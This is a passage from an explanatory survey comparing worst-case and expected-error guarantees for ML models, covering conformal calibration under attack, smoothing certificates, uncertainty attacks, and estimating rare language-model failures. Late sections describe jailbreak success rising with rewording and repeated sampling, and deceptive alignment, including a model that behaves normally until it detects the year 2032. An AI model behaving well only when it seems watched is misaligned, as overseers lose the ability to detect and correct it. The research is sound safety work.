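Without a correction, a 5% error could therefore rise to 8.6% against changes of size 0.14 with noise of 0.5. To keep the error under 5% after the attack, the user runs the formula backwards:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5 ) = Φ( −1.645 − 0.28 ) = Φ( −1.925 ) ≈ 2.7%

With 1,000 calibration cases, the conformal rule requires (errors + 1)/1,001 to be at most 2.7%, which allows 26 errors. The uncorrected 5% target would allow 49. The table repeats this calculation for other radii.

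| Size of change | Corrected target | Errors allowed in 1,000 calibration cases | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 49 | 19 |
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 26 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 14 | 62 |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 3 | 244 |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | none possible | 1,203 |

For prediction sets with 90% coverage, the same correction at size 0.14 means calibrating for 94.1%.

The correction assumes the worst mix of inputs, in which every input has the same error probability. If that probability is 2.7%, an attacker can raise it to 5% on each input, and the average reaches the limit. If the model instead always fails on 2.7% of inputs and never fails on the rest, the smoothing bound implies that the attacker cannot raise any input's error probability, so the average stays at 2.7%. The proof covers every mix through Jensen's inequality, because the bound on error under attack is concave in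 the original error probability. A user can avoid most of the slack for uneven mixes by estimating the error probability of each calibration case separately, but that requires many noisy copies of each case.

### A cheap test in place of the certificate

Zargarbashi and colleagues use this correction to avoid running a full certificate on every new photograph. Their test takes little compute. It approves an answer if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff λ on one noisy copy of the input. High confidence on a single copy doesn't prove that the answer is stable, so they choose λ as follows.

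1. Take a few hundred unlabelled photographs from the distribution met in use, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Add one draw of noise to each photograph and record the model's confidence.
3. Count the photographs that the full certificate refused but the cheap test would approve.
4. Choose the lowest λ for which (count + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the corrected target.

With 500 photographs and a corrected target of 2.7%, the fast test may pass at most 12 that failed certification. Counting these photographs requires no labels, because certification doesn't use them. The count can overstate the fast test's errors, because some stable photographs fail certification.

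On average, at most 5% of future inputs, altered or not, pass the quick test even though their prediction has changed. Allowing for the small chance that smoothing produces a false certificate during calibration raises this bound to 5.1%.

The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and noise of 0.5. Smoothing ran the model 2,000 times per photograph, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The quick test still needs the 50 runs for the label but only one for approval. In the table, an approval counts as wrong if the same photograph failed full certification.

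| Size of change | Certified by the full method | Approved by the cheap test | Approved and correctly labelled | Wrong approvals, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 56.78% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 28.04% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | none | none |

At radius 0.14, the faster test loses about a fifth of the certified photographs and cuts the model runs from 2,000 to 51. At 0.50, it loses almost half. At 0.75, it approves none, because the correction at that radius needs 1,203 calibration photographs and the experiments used between 200 and 500.

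The system can also run the quick test first and the full certificate only when the quick test does not approve a photograph. At size 0.14, this approved 72.35% of photographs, 2.29 percentage points more than the full certificate alone, and the difference is exactly the wrong approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues give an average of 829 runs, based on a refusal rate of 39.9%. However, an approval rate of 56.11% implies a refusal rate of 43.9%, for which their formula gives about 907 runs. Either way, the combined method uses a little less than half the runs of the full certificate, a much smaller reduction than with the quick test alone.

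More intensive calibration recovers some of the lost approvals. With a vision transformer, a larger image model, the full certificate used 10,000 runs per photograph and covered 68.4% at size 0.50, while the basic low-compute test approved 37.5%. A more heavily calibrated version estimated the approval probability of 400 calibration photographs from 20,000 noisy copies of each. It approved 49.8% at size 0.50 and made approvals possible at 0.75, where it approved 38.9%. This calibration takes 8 million model runs, but only has to be done once. Another version uses a single noisy run per input for both the label and the approval. It bounds how often an approved noisy label differs from the model's answer on the clean input, so it doesn't certify a fixed prediction.

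The method also works on text. A classifier sorted news articles into four topics while an attacker could insert tokens, which are words or parts of words. With one insertion, the full certificate covered 89.3% of articles and the lower-compute test covered 70.7%. With five insertions, coverage fell to 14.6% and 4.5%, respectively. The rate of wrong approvals stayed between 3.3% and 4.5% over this range.

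Zargarbashi and colleagues also attacked the test directly on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.12, the test approved 44.9% of the attacked images, and 0.69% of all images were wrong approvals. The average rate of wrong approvals stayed below 5% at every radius. A rate well above 5% would have pointed to a mistake in the proof or the code, but this result can't confirm the bound.

### What the average gives up

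Unlike the full certificate, the quick test guarantees nothing about any particular photograph. Its 5% limit on wrong approvals is a share of all inputs, so users who want to know how often an approval is wrong need to divide by the fraction of inputs approved. On ImageNet, the test wrongly approved 2.29% of all photographs, which is 4.1% of those it approved. If wrong approvals reached the permitted 5% of all photographs and the test still approved 56%, about one approval in eleven would be wrong.

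Wrong approvals are also more common in some classes than in others. On CIFAR-10 at size 0.12, where the corrected target is 2.97%, they made up 2.08% of dog images and 3.46% of truck images. The differences are larger among approved images, because the test approves few images of some animals. About 12% of approved cat and deer images lacked a full certificate, compared with 3.8% of approved ship images. As with groups in ordinary conformal prediction, a separate cutoff for each class would address this but would need more calibration data.

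Most false approvals have a confidence just above the cutoff. In the same experiment, about one in ten images with a confidence between 0.66 and 0.88 was a wrong approval, compared with one in a thousand among the most confident tenth. A system could therefore run the full certificate only on approvals near the cutoff and accept the rest, which would take an amount of computation between those of the two modes above.

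The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 500 calibration images at size 0.12, the rate of wrong approvals on clean images averaged 2.80% over 500 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded the corrected target of 2.97%. With 5,000 images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points, but the average moved closer to the target, so a larger calibration set doesn't make it rare for a split to exceed the target.

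An attacker can violate the assumption about clean inputs by choosing ones that the test handles badly, and the guarantee on average error then no longer applies. The attacker can also submit the same input repeatedly. If the test uses new noise each time and an altered photograph has a 10% chance of approval per submission, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one approval. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where a bounded rate of mistakes is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It is much less suitable for a face recognition login, where a single wrong approval may let an intruder in.

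### Calibrating on attacked inputs

A simpler defence is to attack the calibration photographs before computing the threshold. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse how the strength of that attack affects coverage. If attackers later use the same method at the same strength, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again, and coverage returns to the target level. A stronger calibration attack raises the threshold, which enlarges the prediction sets and pushes coverage above the target, while a weaker one leaves coverage below it.

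Users rarely know an attack's strength in advance, so Qian and Xing ask for coverage within a band, for example between 87% and 93%. Suppose coverage falls by one percentage point for each extra step by which the attacker may change the brightness. Calibrating against four steps then keeps coverage in the band for attacks of one to seven steps, and calibrating against six steps does so for attacks of three to nine. Both ranges have the same length, which depends only on the width of the band and how sharply the scores respond to an attack.

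The analysis is an approximation for weak attacks on smooth models, and it uses ℓ2 distance while the experiments use ℓ∞. More seriously, the threshold protects against the attack used in calibration, but not against every change of the same size. Qian and Xing used a fast, single-step attack. A slower search within the same limit could find more damaging changes and push coverage below the band. The smoothing methods avoid this weakness because their bound holds for any change within the radius.

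Qian and Xing also report that adversarial training makes the prediction sets smaller under attack. This makes sense because a network trained on altered images gives the correct label a higher probability when the input is altered. The attacked calibration scores are then lower, and a lower threshold lets in fewer wrong labels. The sets may not shrink on clean images, because adversarial training tends to make a network less confident on them.

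### Attacks on uncertainty estimates

An attacker may want to change a model's confidence without changing its answer. If a hospital sends a doctor the scans its model is uncertain about, an attacker could overwhelm the doctor by raising the model's uncertainty on every scan, or let doubtful scans through unchecked by lowering it. A certificate that the predicted class won't change prevents neither attack, because in a two-class problem the attacker could still move the confidence in that class between 51% and 99%.

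Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues tested whether adversarial training helps against uncertainty attacks (*On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, 2026). They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same probability. For each image, they searched for the changes that raise and lower the entropy most, and called the difference between the two resulting entropies the uncertainty span.

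Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. If the true probability of a class is z, ordinary training leads the model to report z. Adversarial training leads it to report

z − β × (2z − 1)

where β is how far an attacker can still move the reported probability. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model reports 0.82, so its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Adversarial training therefore makes models underconfident. Ledda and colleagues argue that this helps against an attacker who wants to lower the uncertainty, since he starts from a higher value. The theorem doesn't prove that part, because a higher start is no help if the attacker can also move the entropy further.

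The argument is stronger when the attacker wants to raise the uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't reach the boundary can't raise the entropy to its maximum.

The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained classifiers and 8,000 images from each of two benchmarks. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Excluding one network on which such attacks are unreliable, the average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 2.30. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91. The attacks thus changed the estimates substantially, but not across their full range. After the attack that lowers uncertainty, 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4 of the 8 ImageNet networks were still not overconfident on average.

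Ledda and colleagues also compared two networks that label every pixel of an image. The average span was 2.64 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks have different designs, so adversarial training may not account for all of the gap.

Accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how stable a network's uncertainty is. The CIFAR-10 network with the largest span kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, while the one with the smallest reliable span kept only 52.5%. The first network also failed a more practical test, which used entropy to separate familiar images from images of classes the network had never seen. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. When the attacker altered the unfamiliar images, this network's AUROC fell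 from 0.840 to 0.348, so unfamiliar images usually received lower uncertainty than familiar ones. The AUROC of five other adversarially trained networks fell from 0.816–0.836 to 0.642–0.676.

These spans are all lower limits because they come from attacks. They also give little information about epistemic uncertainty, since the entropy came from single networks and not from disagreement between several. A user who needs a guarantee for the confidence can smooth it by averaging over noisy copies of the input. If a label has an average probability of 0.90 with noise of σ = 0.5, no change of size 0.14 to the input can move that average below 0.84 or above 0.94.

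## Whether one guarantee can replace the other

A combined guarantee contains both an average and a maximum, so it does not show whether a user could drop one of them. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness and uncertainty quantification in general cannot replace each other, but only part of their argument applies to worst-case and expected-error guarantees.

### Three differences and how well they hold up

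Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as a relation between a target, such as a model's accuracy, and a modifier, such as the lighting. A target is robust if no setting of the modifier within a stated domain changes the target by more than a stated tolerance.

For example, suppose a classifier loses 2 points of accuracy in dim light, 3 in bright light and 7 under a flickering lamp. With a tolerance of 5 points, its accuracy is not robust to lighting, because the loss under the flickering lamp is too large. If 80% of scans come from dim rooms, 15% from bright ones and 5% from rooms with a flickering lamp, the average loss is 2.4 points, which is within the tolerance.

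Freiesleben and Grote name two differences between robustness and uncertainty quantification besides how much each scenario counts. Robustness covers only the scenarios in its domain, while uncertainty quantification considers all possible scenarios, though it may give some of them no weight. Uncertainty quantification also estimates a quantity, while robustness is a property that a target either has or lacks. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that the two are complementary guides to action. Robustness limits the damage in the worst case, whereas an uncertainty estimate can look reassuring when a devastating outcome is unlikely.

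The most defensible difference between the two guarantees is how they weight conditions. If flickering lamps became ten times rarer and dim rooms took their place, the average loss would fall from 2.4 to about 2.2 points, but the classifier would still fail the robustness test. Conditional value at risk and ambiguity sets lie between these two extremes, so the difference is one of degree, but nobody can calculate the 7-point loss from the average of 2.4.

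The difference in scope is smaller than it sounds, because both guarantees can miss errors. Suppose the classifier fails on every scan from a new type of machine. If its developers left that machine out of the domain, the robustness result doesn't cover it. If they gave it a weight of 0.1% in the average and its true share is 2%, the average counts only a twentieth of those errors. Averages do have an advantage in covering unforeseen scenarios. A random sample of cases includes them roughly in proportion to how often they occur, whereas a perturbation set contains only what its designer put in.

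Whether a guarantee is a quantity or a yes-or-no property depends mostly on how it is stated. The worst-case guarantee can be stated as the smallest tolerance the classifier passes, which is 7 points, and the expected-error guarantee can be stated as the true-or-false claim that the average loss is at most 3 points.

Freiesleben and Grote give a better reason in the same paper why robustness can't stand alone. They point out that robustness is relative to the model's initial performance, so analysing it makes sense only for a model that already does well on data like its training data. By their definition, for example, a classifier that is wrong on every scan in every light is perfectly robust.

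They also consider robustness most useful for evaluating whole models, because nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to every way of training a model or every place it might be used. They consider uncertainty quantification more important for single predictions, such as when a doctor with one scan needs to know how far to trust the model's answer.

For guarantees, this division is nearly reversed. A certificate covers one input, while an expected-error bound covers a population, and Barber and colleagues proved that useful distribution-free coverage for each single input is impossible. The doctor can therefore have a proof that slight noise won't change the diagnosis, but only an estimate of how likely the diagnosis is to be right. Freiesleben and Grote themselves list single predictions among the possible targets of robustness. They cite a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to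 48 hours ahead. Its developers varied the weight of diagnostic markers to check that its output depended on clinically meaningful information.

Their reason also does not hold for some whole models. For example, a hospital that knows how many scans each of its machines produces can assign probabilities to the machines.

### Counting disasters in the average

Defenders of expected loss argue that it can account for unlikely disasters if they are assigned a large enough loss. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and occurs in 2% of cases, while a disaster has a loss of 1,000,000 and occurs in one case per million. The expected loss is 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, and the disaster accounts for 98% of it.

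Expected loss also measures how much prevention is worth. A safeguard that rules out the disaster is worth using if it adds 0.5 to the loss on every case, but not if it adds 2. Someone who minimised only the largest loss would use it even if it added 900,000 to every case. If the probabilities and losses are right, a worst-case rule never does better on average than choosing by expected loss.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. If the disaster's probability could be anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, it contributes between 100 and 0.01 to the expected loss, and either safeguard could be worthwhile or wasteful. Narrowing the range takes a lot of data, since a tester needs about 3 million independent cases without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million.

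Conformal risk control has the same problem because its rule adds the largest possible loss to the total. If the largest possible loss is 1,000,000, guaranteeing an expected loss of at most 1 requires at least 999,999 calibration cases, even if all of them have zero loss.

An opponent makes the problem harder because his actions change the probabilities. An input that fools the model may be one in a million today but common next week, once someone has found and shared it. An analyst could include the opponent's behaviour in the calculation, but if the opponent always picks the most damaging input, the expected loss equals the worst-case loss. Similarly, Wald's cautious choice is also the best choice under a least favourable prior.

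*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often conflate them. The reason matters here because more data can narrow down an unknown probability as long as it stays the same, but an opponent can change his choices in response to whatever the developer fixes. An expected-loss guarantee can therefore replace a worst-case one when the probabilities are measurable and stable.

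### When only the worst case seems to matter

The opposite argument is that an opponent can exploit rare errors. Suppose a filter misses one harmful message in 10,000. Someone who finds such a message can send it repeatedly and succeed every time. A worst-case guarantee covers this person's attacks, whatever their skill or motives. It also limits the average loss over any mixture of the cases it covers.

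This argument would be decisive if the set contained everything the opponent could do. Freiesleben and Grote cite an attack in which a coloured patch placed in the scene disabled the system that self-driving cars use to track visual motion. A patch changes a small part of the image by a large amount, so a certificate for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover it.

A system with a worst-case guarantee can also be too cautious to use. A filter that blocks every message has a perfect guarantee on harmful messages, because none gets through under any attack, but it also blocks every harmless message. For any less extreme filter, the operator has to know how often, on average, it blocks harmless messages.

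Finally, a certified answer can still be wrong. Robust error counts wrong answers, but bounding it for future inputs requires labelled examples and an assumption about where they came from, so the resulting guarantee is again about an average over inputs.

### Uncertainty where robustness runs out

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) assume that no model will be robust in every situation, because nobody can collect enough data to cover them all. They say a model should report high uncertainty where it isn't robust, so that a self-driving car, for example, can hand control to a human. They therefore give robustness and uncertainty estimation equal importance in *Shifts*, their collection of datasets for testing models on shifted data.

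Weather models can lack robustness to changes in climate and season. In one experiment, models trained on tropical, dry and mild climates were tested on snowy and polar ones, at a different time of year. The accuracy of a ten-model ensemble at classifying rain and snow fell from 68.2% to 46.7%, and its average error in predicting temperature rose from 1.11 to 1.75 degrees.

Malinin and colleagues measure robustness and uncertainty together with an error-retention curve. An imagined expert replaces the model's predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and the curve shows the average error that remains. Suppose four forecasts have squared errors of 9, 4, 1 and 0. If the model is most uncertain about the forecasts with the largest errors, the average error falls from 3.5 to 1.25, 0.25 and then 0. If its uncertainty ranks them in the opposite order, the average stays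 at 3.5 after the first replacement, then falls to 3.25 and 2.25, and reaches 0 only after the fourth.

Better forecasts or better uncertainty estimates can lower the curve, and either improvement helps a team that always has an expert available. But it is impossible to tell from the area under the curve alone which of the two improved. A model with poor forecasts can score well if it ranks cases accurately by uncertainty, but it will do badly when no expert is available.

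The argument shows that users need something for cases that robustness guarantees don't cover, but not that uncertainty estimates will work there. Detavernier and De Bock found that these estimates ranked predictions less well as the shift grew, and in tests by Ledda and colleagues, an attacker could make predictions on unfamiliar images look more certain than those on familiar ones. The estimates can therefore fail under the same conditions as the model's accuracy, and no theorem guarantees them under a shift that nobody has described.

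### A medical classifier with no opponent

How much each guarantee contributes depends on the task. A classifier that reads chest X-rays usually has no attacker, so a hospital mainly wants to know how often the classifier will be wrong. Certificates of robustness to tiny pixel changes cover alterations that nobody has a reason to make. Training for them might also lower accuracy. A drop of ten percentage points, as happened on small photographs, would mean 100 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

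An expected-error guarantee isn't enough, however, if the classifier is used at a different hospital. Freiesleben and Grote describe a pneumonia classifier that relied on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the images. Relying on these details works at the hospitals that supplied the data, so a test there yields a low, valid error bound, but the classifier makes more errors at a hospital without the hooks. A pixel certificate wouldn't help, because removing a hook changes its pixels by far more than the certified radius.

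A more useful worst case is the highest average error over a list of hospitals or machines. For a classifier that detects COVID-19, Freiesleben and Grote suggest checking whether accuracy is similar across X-ray devices. If the classifier makes no errors on 59 independent cases from one device, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that device is below 5%. For this bound to hold on four devices at once with 95% confidence, it is enough to require 98.75% confidence for each, which takes 86 error-free cases per device, or 344 in total.

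Patients may also react to the classifier without wanting it to fail. In another example from the same paper, a hospital uses a model to decide whom to treat first, and high-risk patients or people who distrust algorithms start to avoid it. The remaining patients differ from those in the calibration data, so the hospital has to repeat the test from time to time.

The EU's AI Act also treats accuracy and robustness separately. Once Article 15 applies, it will require appropriate levels of both in high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. It doesn't require either kind of mathematical guarantee.

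### A filter facing people who search for its failures

People try to get past a filter that screens messages for harmful requests, so its error rate on last month's messages is weak evidence of how it will handle the messages they write next. Freiesleben and Grote note that attackers don't need to see inside a model, because attacks that work on one model often work on another. They also note that most defences stop only certain attacks.

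The average still matters if the number of attempts is limited. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1% | 63% |

An operator can make an attack much harder without any worst-case guarantee by closing accounts after 20 refusals and making failures a hundred times rarer. This partly answers the claim that only the worst case matters, and would fully answer it if attackers chose their attempts at random.

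Real attackers can learn from each attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that just rewording a harmful request could change a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who notices which wordings come closest to producing a harmful answer can concentrate on those. The paper also cites Beyer and colleagues (2026), who found that drawing several answers per attempt made attacks more successful and more efficient. The percentages in the table are therefore too low for a skilled attacker.

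Certificates cover only part of this threat. Zargarbashi and colleagues could certify only a small share of news articles against five inserted tokens, and those certificates don't cover a complete rewording, which changes far more of the text.

Most users of the filter aren't attacking it. If they send a million harmless messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, that is 10,000 blocked messages a day. These users don't adapt their messages to get them blocked, so an expected-error guarantee suits them. The operator needs a worst-case guarantee for missed harmful messages and an expected-error guarantee for wrongly blocked harmless ones, because either guarantee alone would leave one of the two errors uncontrolled.

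### A language model answering 100 million requests a day

Even without an adversary, a very low failure rate can matter when a system handles many requests. If a language model answers 100 million requests a day and fails on one in a million, it produces about 100 failures a day. The table shows how much testing it would take to confirm lower rates with 95% confidence, if every test request succeeded and came from the same distribution as real ones.

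| Goal | Highest failure rate | Test requests needed | Equivalent in daily traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failures a day on average | 1 in a million | 3 million | 43 minutes |
| One failure a day on average | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 days |
| One failure a year on average | 1 in 36.5 billion | 109 billion | 3 years |
| At most a 1% chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 3.6 trillion | 11 trillion | 300 years |

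Whether 100 failures a day are acceptable depends on the harm each one does. A company can probably tolerate 100 wrong recipes, because it can apologise and correct them. The argument for a worst-case guarantee concerns failures that do severe, irreversible damage before anyone can respond. A low average failure rate helps little in those cases, because the developer gets no chance to learn from the first failure.

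This argument allows a model to make some errors. It separates mistakes made in confusion from failures in which a system competently pursues a goal that its developers never intended. The worst-case requirement can focus on the second kind, because a capable system with the wrong goal pushes steadily in one direction, whereas confused behaviour doesn't, though it may still be harmful. A developer could assign a loss of 1 to catastrophic outputs and 0 to everything else, require a maximum loss of 0 over all inputs, and control ordinary errors on average.

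Three approaches might provide such a guarantee, but each has a serious gap. One is adversarial training against catastrophic outputs. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, starting from two seconds, the 25th takes more than a year and the 35th more than 1,000 years. Failures that the search never reached may still occur in real use.

A developer could instead try to prove that no such input exists. The proof would need a precise definition of a catastrophic output, and verifiers can't yet handle models of this size.

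The remaining approach is to inspect the model's internal workings. A model becomes competent through training, so any part of it that acts competently must have done something useful on the training data. Signs of a wrong goal might therefore be visible on ordinary inputs. But nobody can yet show that an inspection would reveal every sign, and a developer who trains away the visible ones may be left with those that are hardest to see.

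Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training, is a particularly difficult case. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes it as a dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare failures, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test with ordinary inputs from before that year would reveal the problem.

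### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Several researchers try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to occur, a more modest aim than ruling them out. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated the probability that a random input would make a model choose a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each input distribution, and they picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

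Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the probability of a failure is one in a million in ordinary use and one in ten under the new distribution. Each sampled failure then counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001 of a failure. If 100 of 1,000 sampled inputs fail, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, which is one in a million.

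The method depends on finding every important kind of failure. If another kind occurs nine times in a million but almost never appears in the new distribution, most runs will give an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate is ten in a million. The estimate can be far too low, so it can't serve as an upper bound.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a failing input. It splits each of the model's internal states into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. They remain interested in such methods because finding a failing input can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, if a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody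 could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random would give the probability of that output.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method that approaches a failure in stages. It keeps the internal states closest to the failure, generates variations of them and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The recombination method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when missing a real danger was much worse than raising a false alarm. This tendency does not guarantee that an estimate is high enough, and these experiments also used small models, with up to four layers.

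Work on larger models has focused on the randomness of their answers. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five language models trained to refuse them. For one model, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single answer to 74.0% with 10,000. Another model also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so testing one answer per request did not reveal the difference between the two.

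They then applied importance sampling, using a modified version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the plain sampling used 10,000 answers per request, so it can't confirm rates much below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are far below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights and another model to judge which answers are harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, a later forum post, claims a further large gain in efficiency over importance sampling.

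Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They estimate each test request's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a trend to the ten highest values and extend it. Under this trend, −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

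For instance, suppose the riskiest request has a p of about 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third, to 3.1, would put p at about 4.6% among 10,000 requests, and one more would put it at about 13% among 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, their forecasts for the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time. They also show that total risk can be high even if no single request is dangerous. If each of 50,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 99.3%.

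All these methods estimate an average over a stated distribution, so they help when failures are rare but not when the distribution changes. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. For ordinary traffic, those assumptions may be accurate enough to predict whether a company should expect one failure a day or a thousand. But when people reword their requests until one works, their requests no longer come from the distribution used for the forecast.

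Wu and Hilton describe a way to get closer to a worst-case guarantee. A developer could choose a distribution that gives some probability to every input that might occur in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. If each of these inputs had a probability of at least one in a trillion, a proof that catastrophic outputs were rarer than that would rule them out completely.

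This is impractical for single messages because there are too many possible ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ messages of 100 tokens, so some must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, whereas Wu and Hilton tested their methods down to 10⁻⁹. A developer could instead give weight to broad kinds of input, such as all messages that mention a date after 2031. The methods could then estimate the required probabilities, but a low estimate would show only that failures are rare within each kind, and the developer would have to think of the right kinds in advance.
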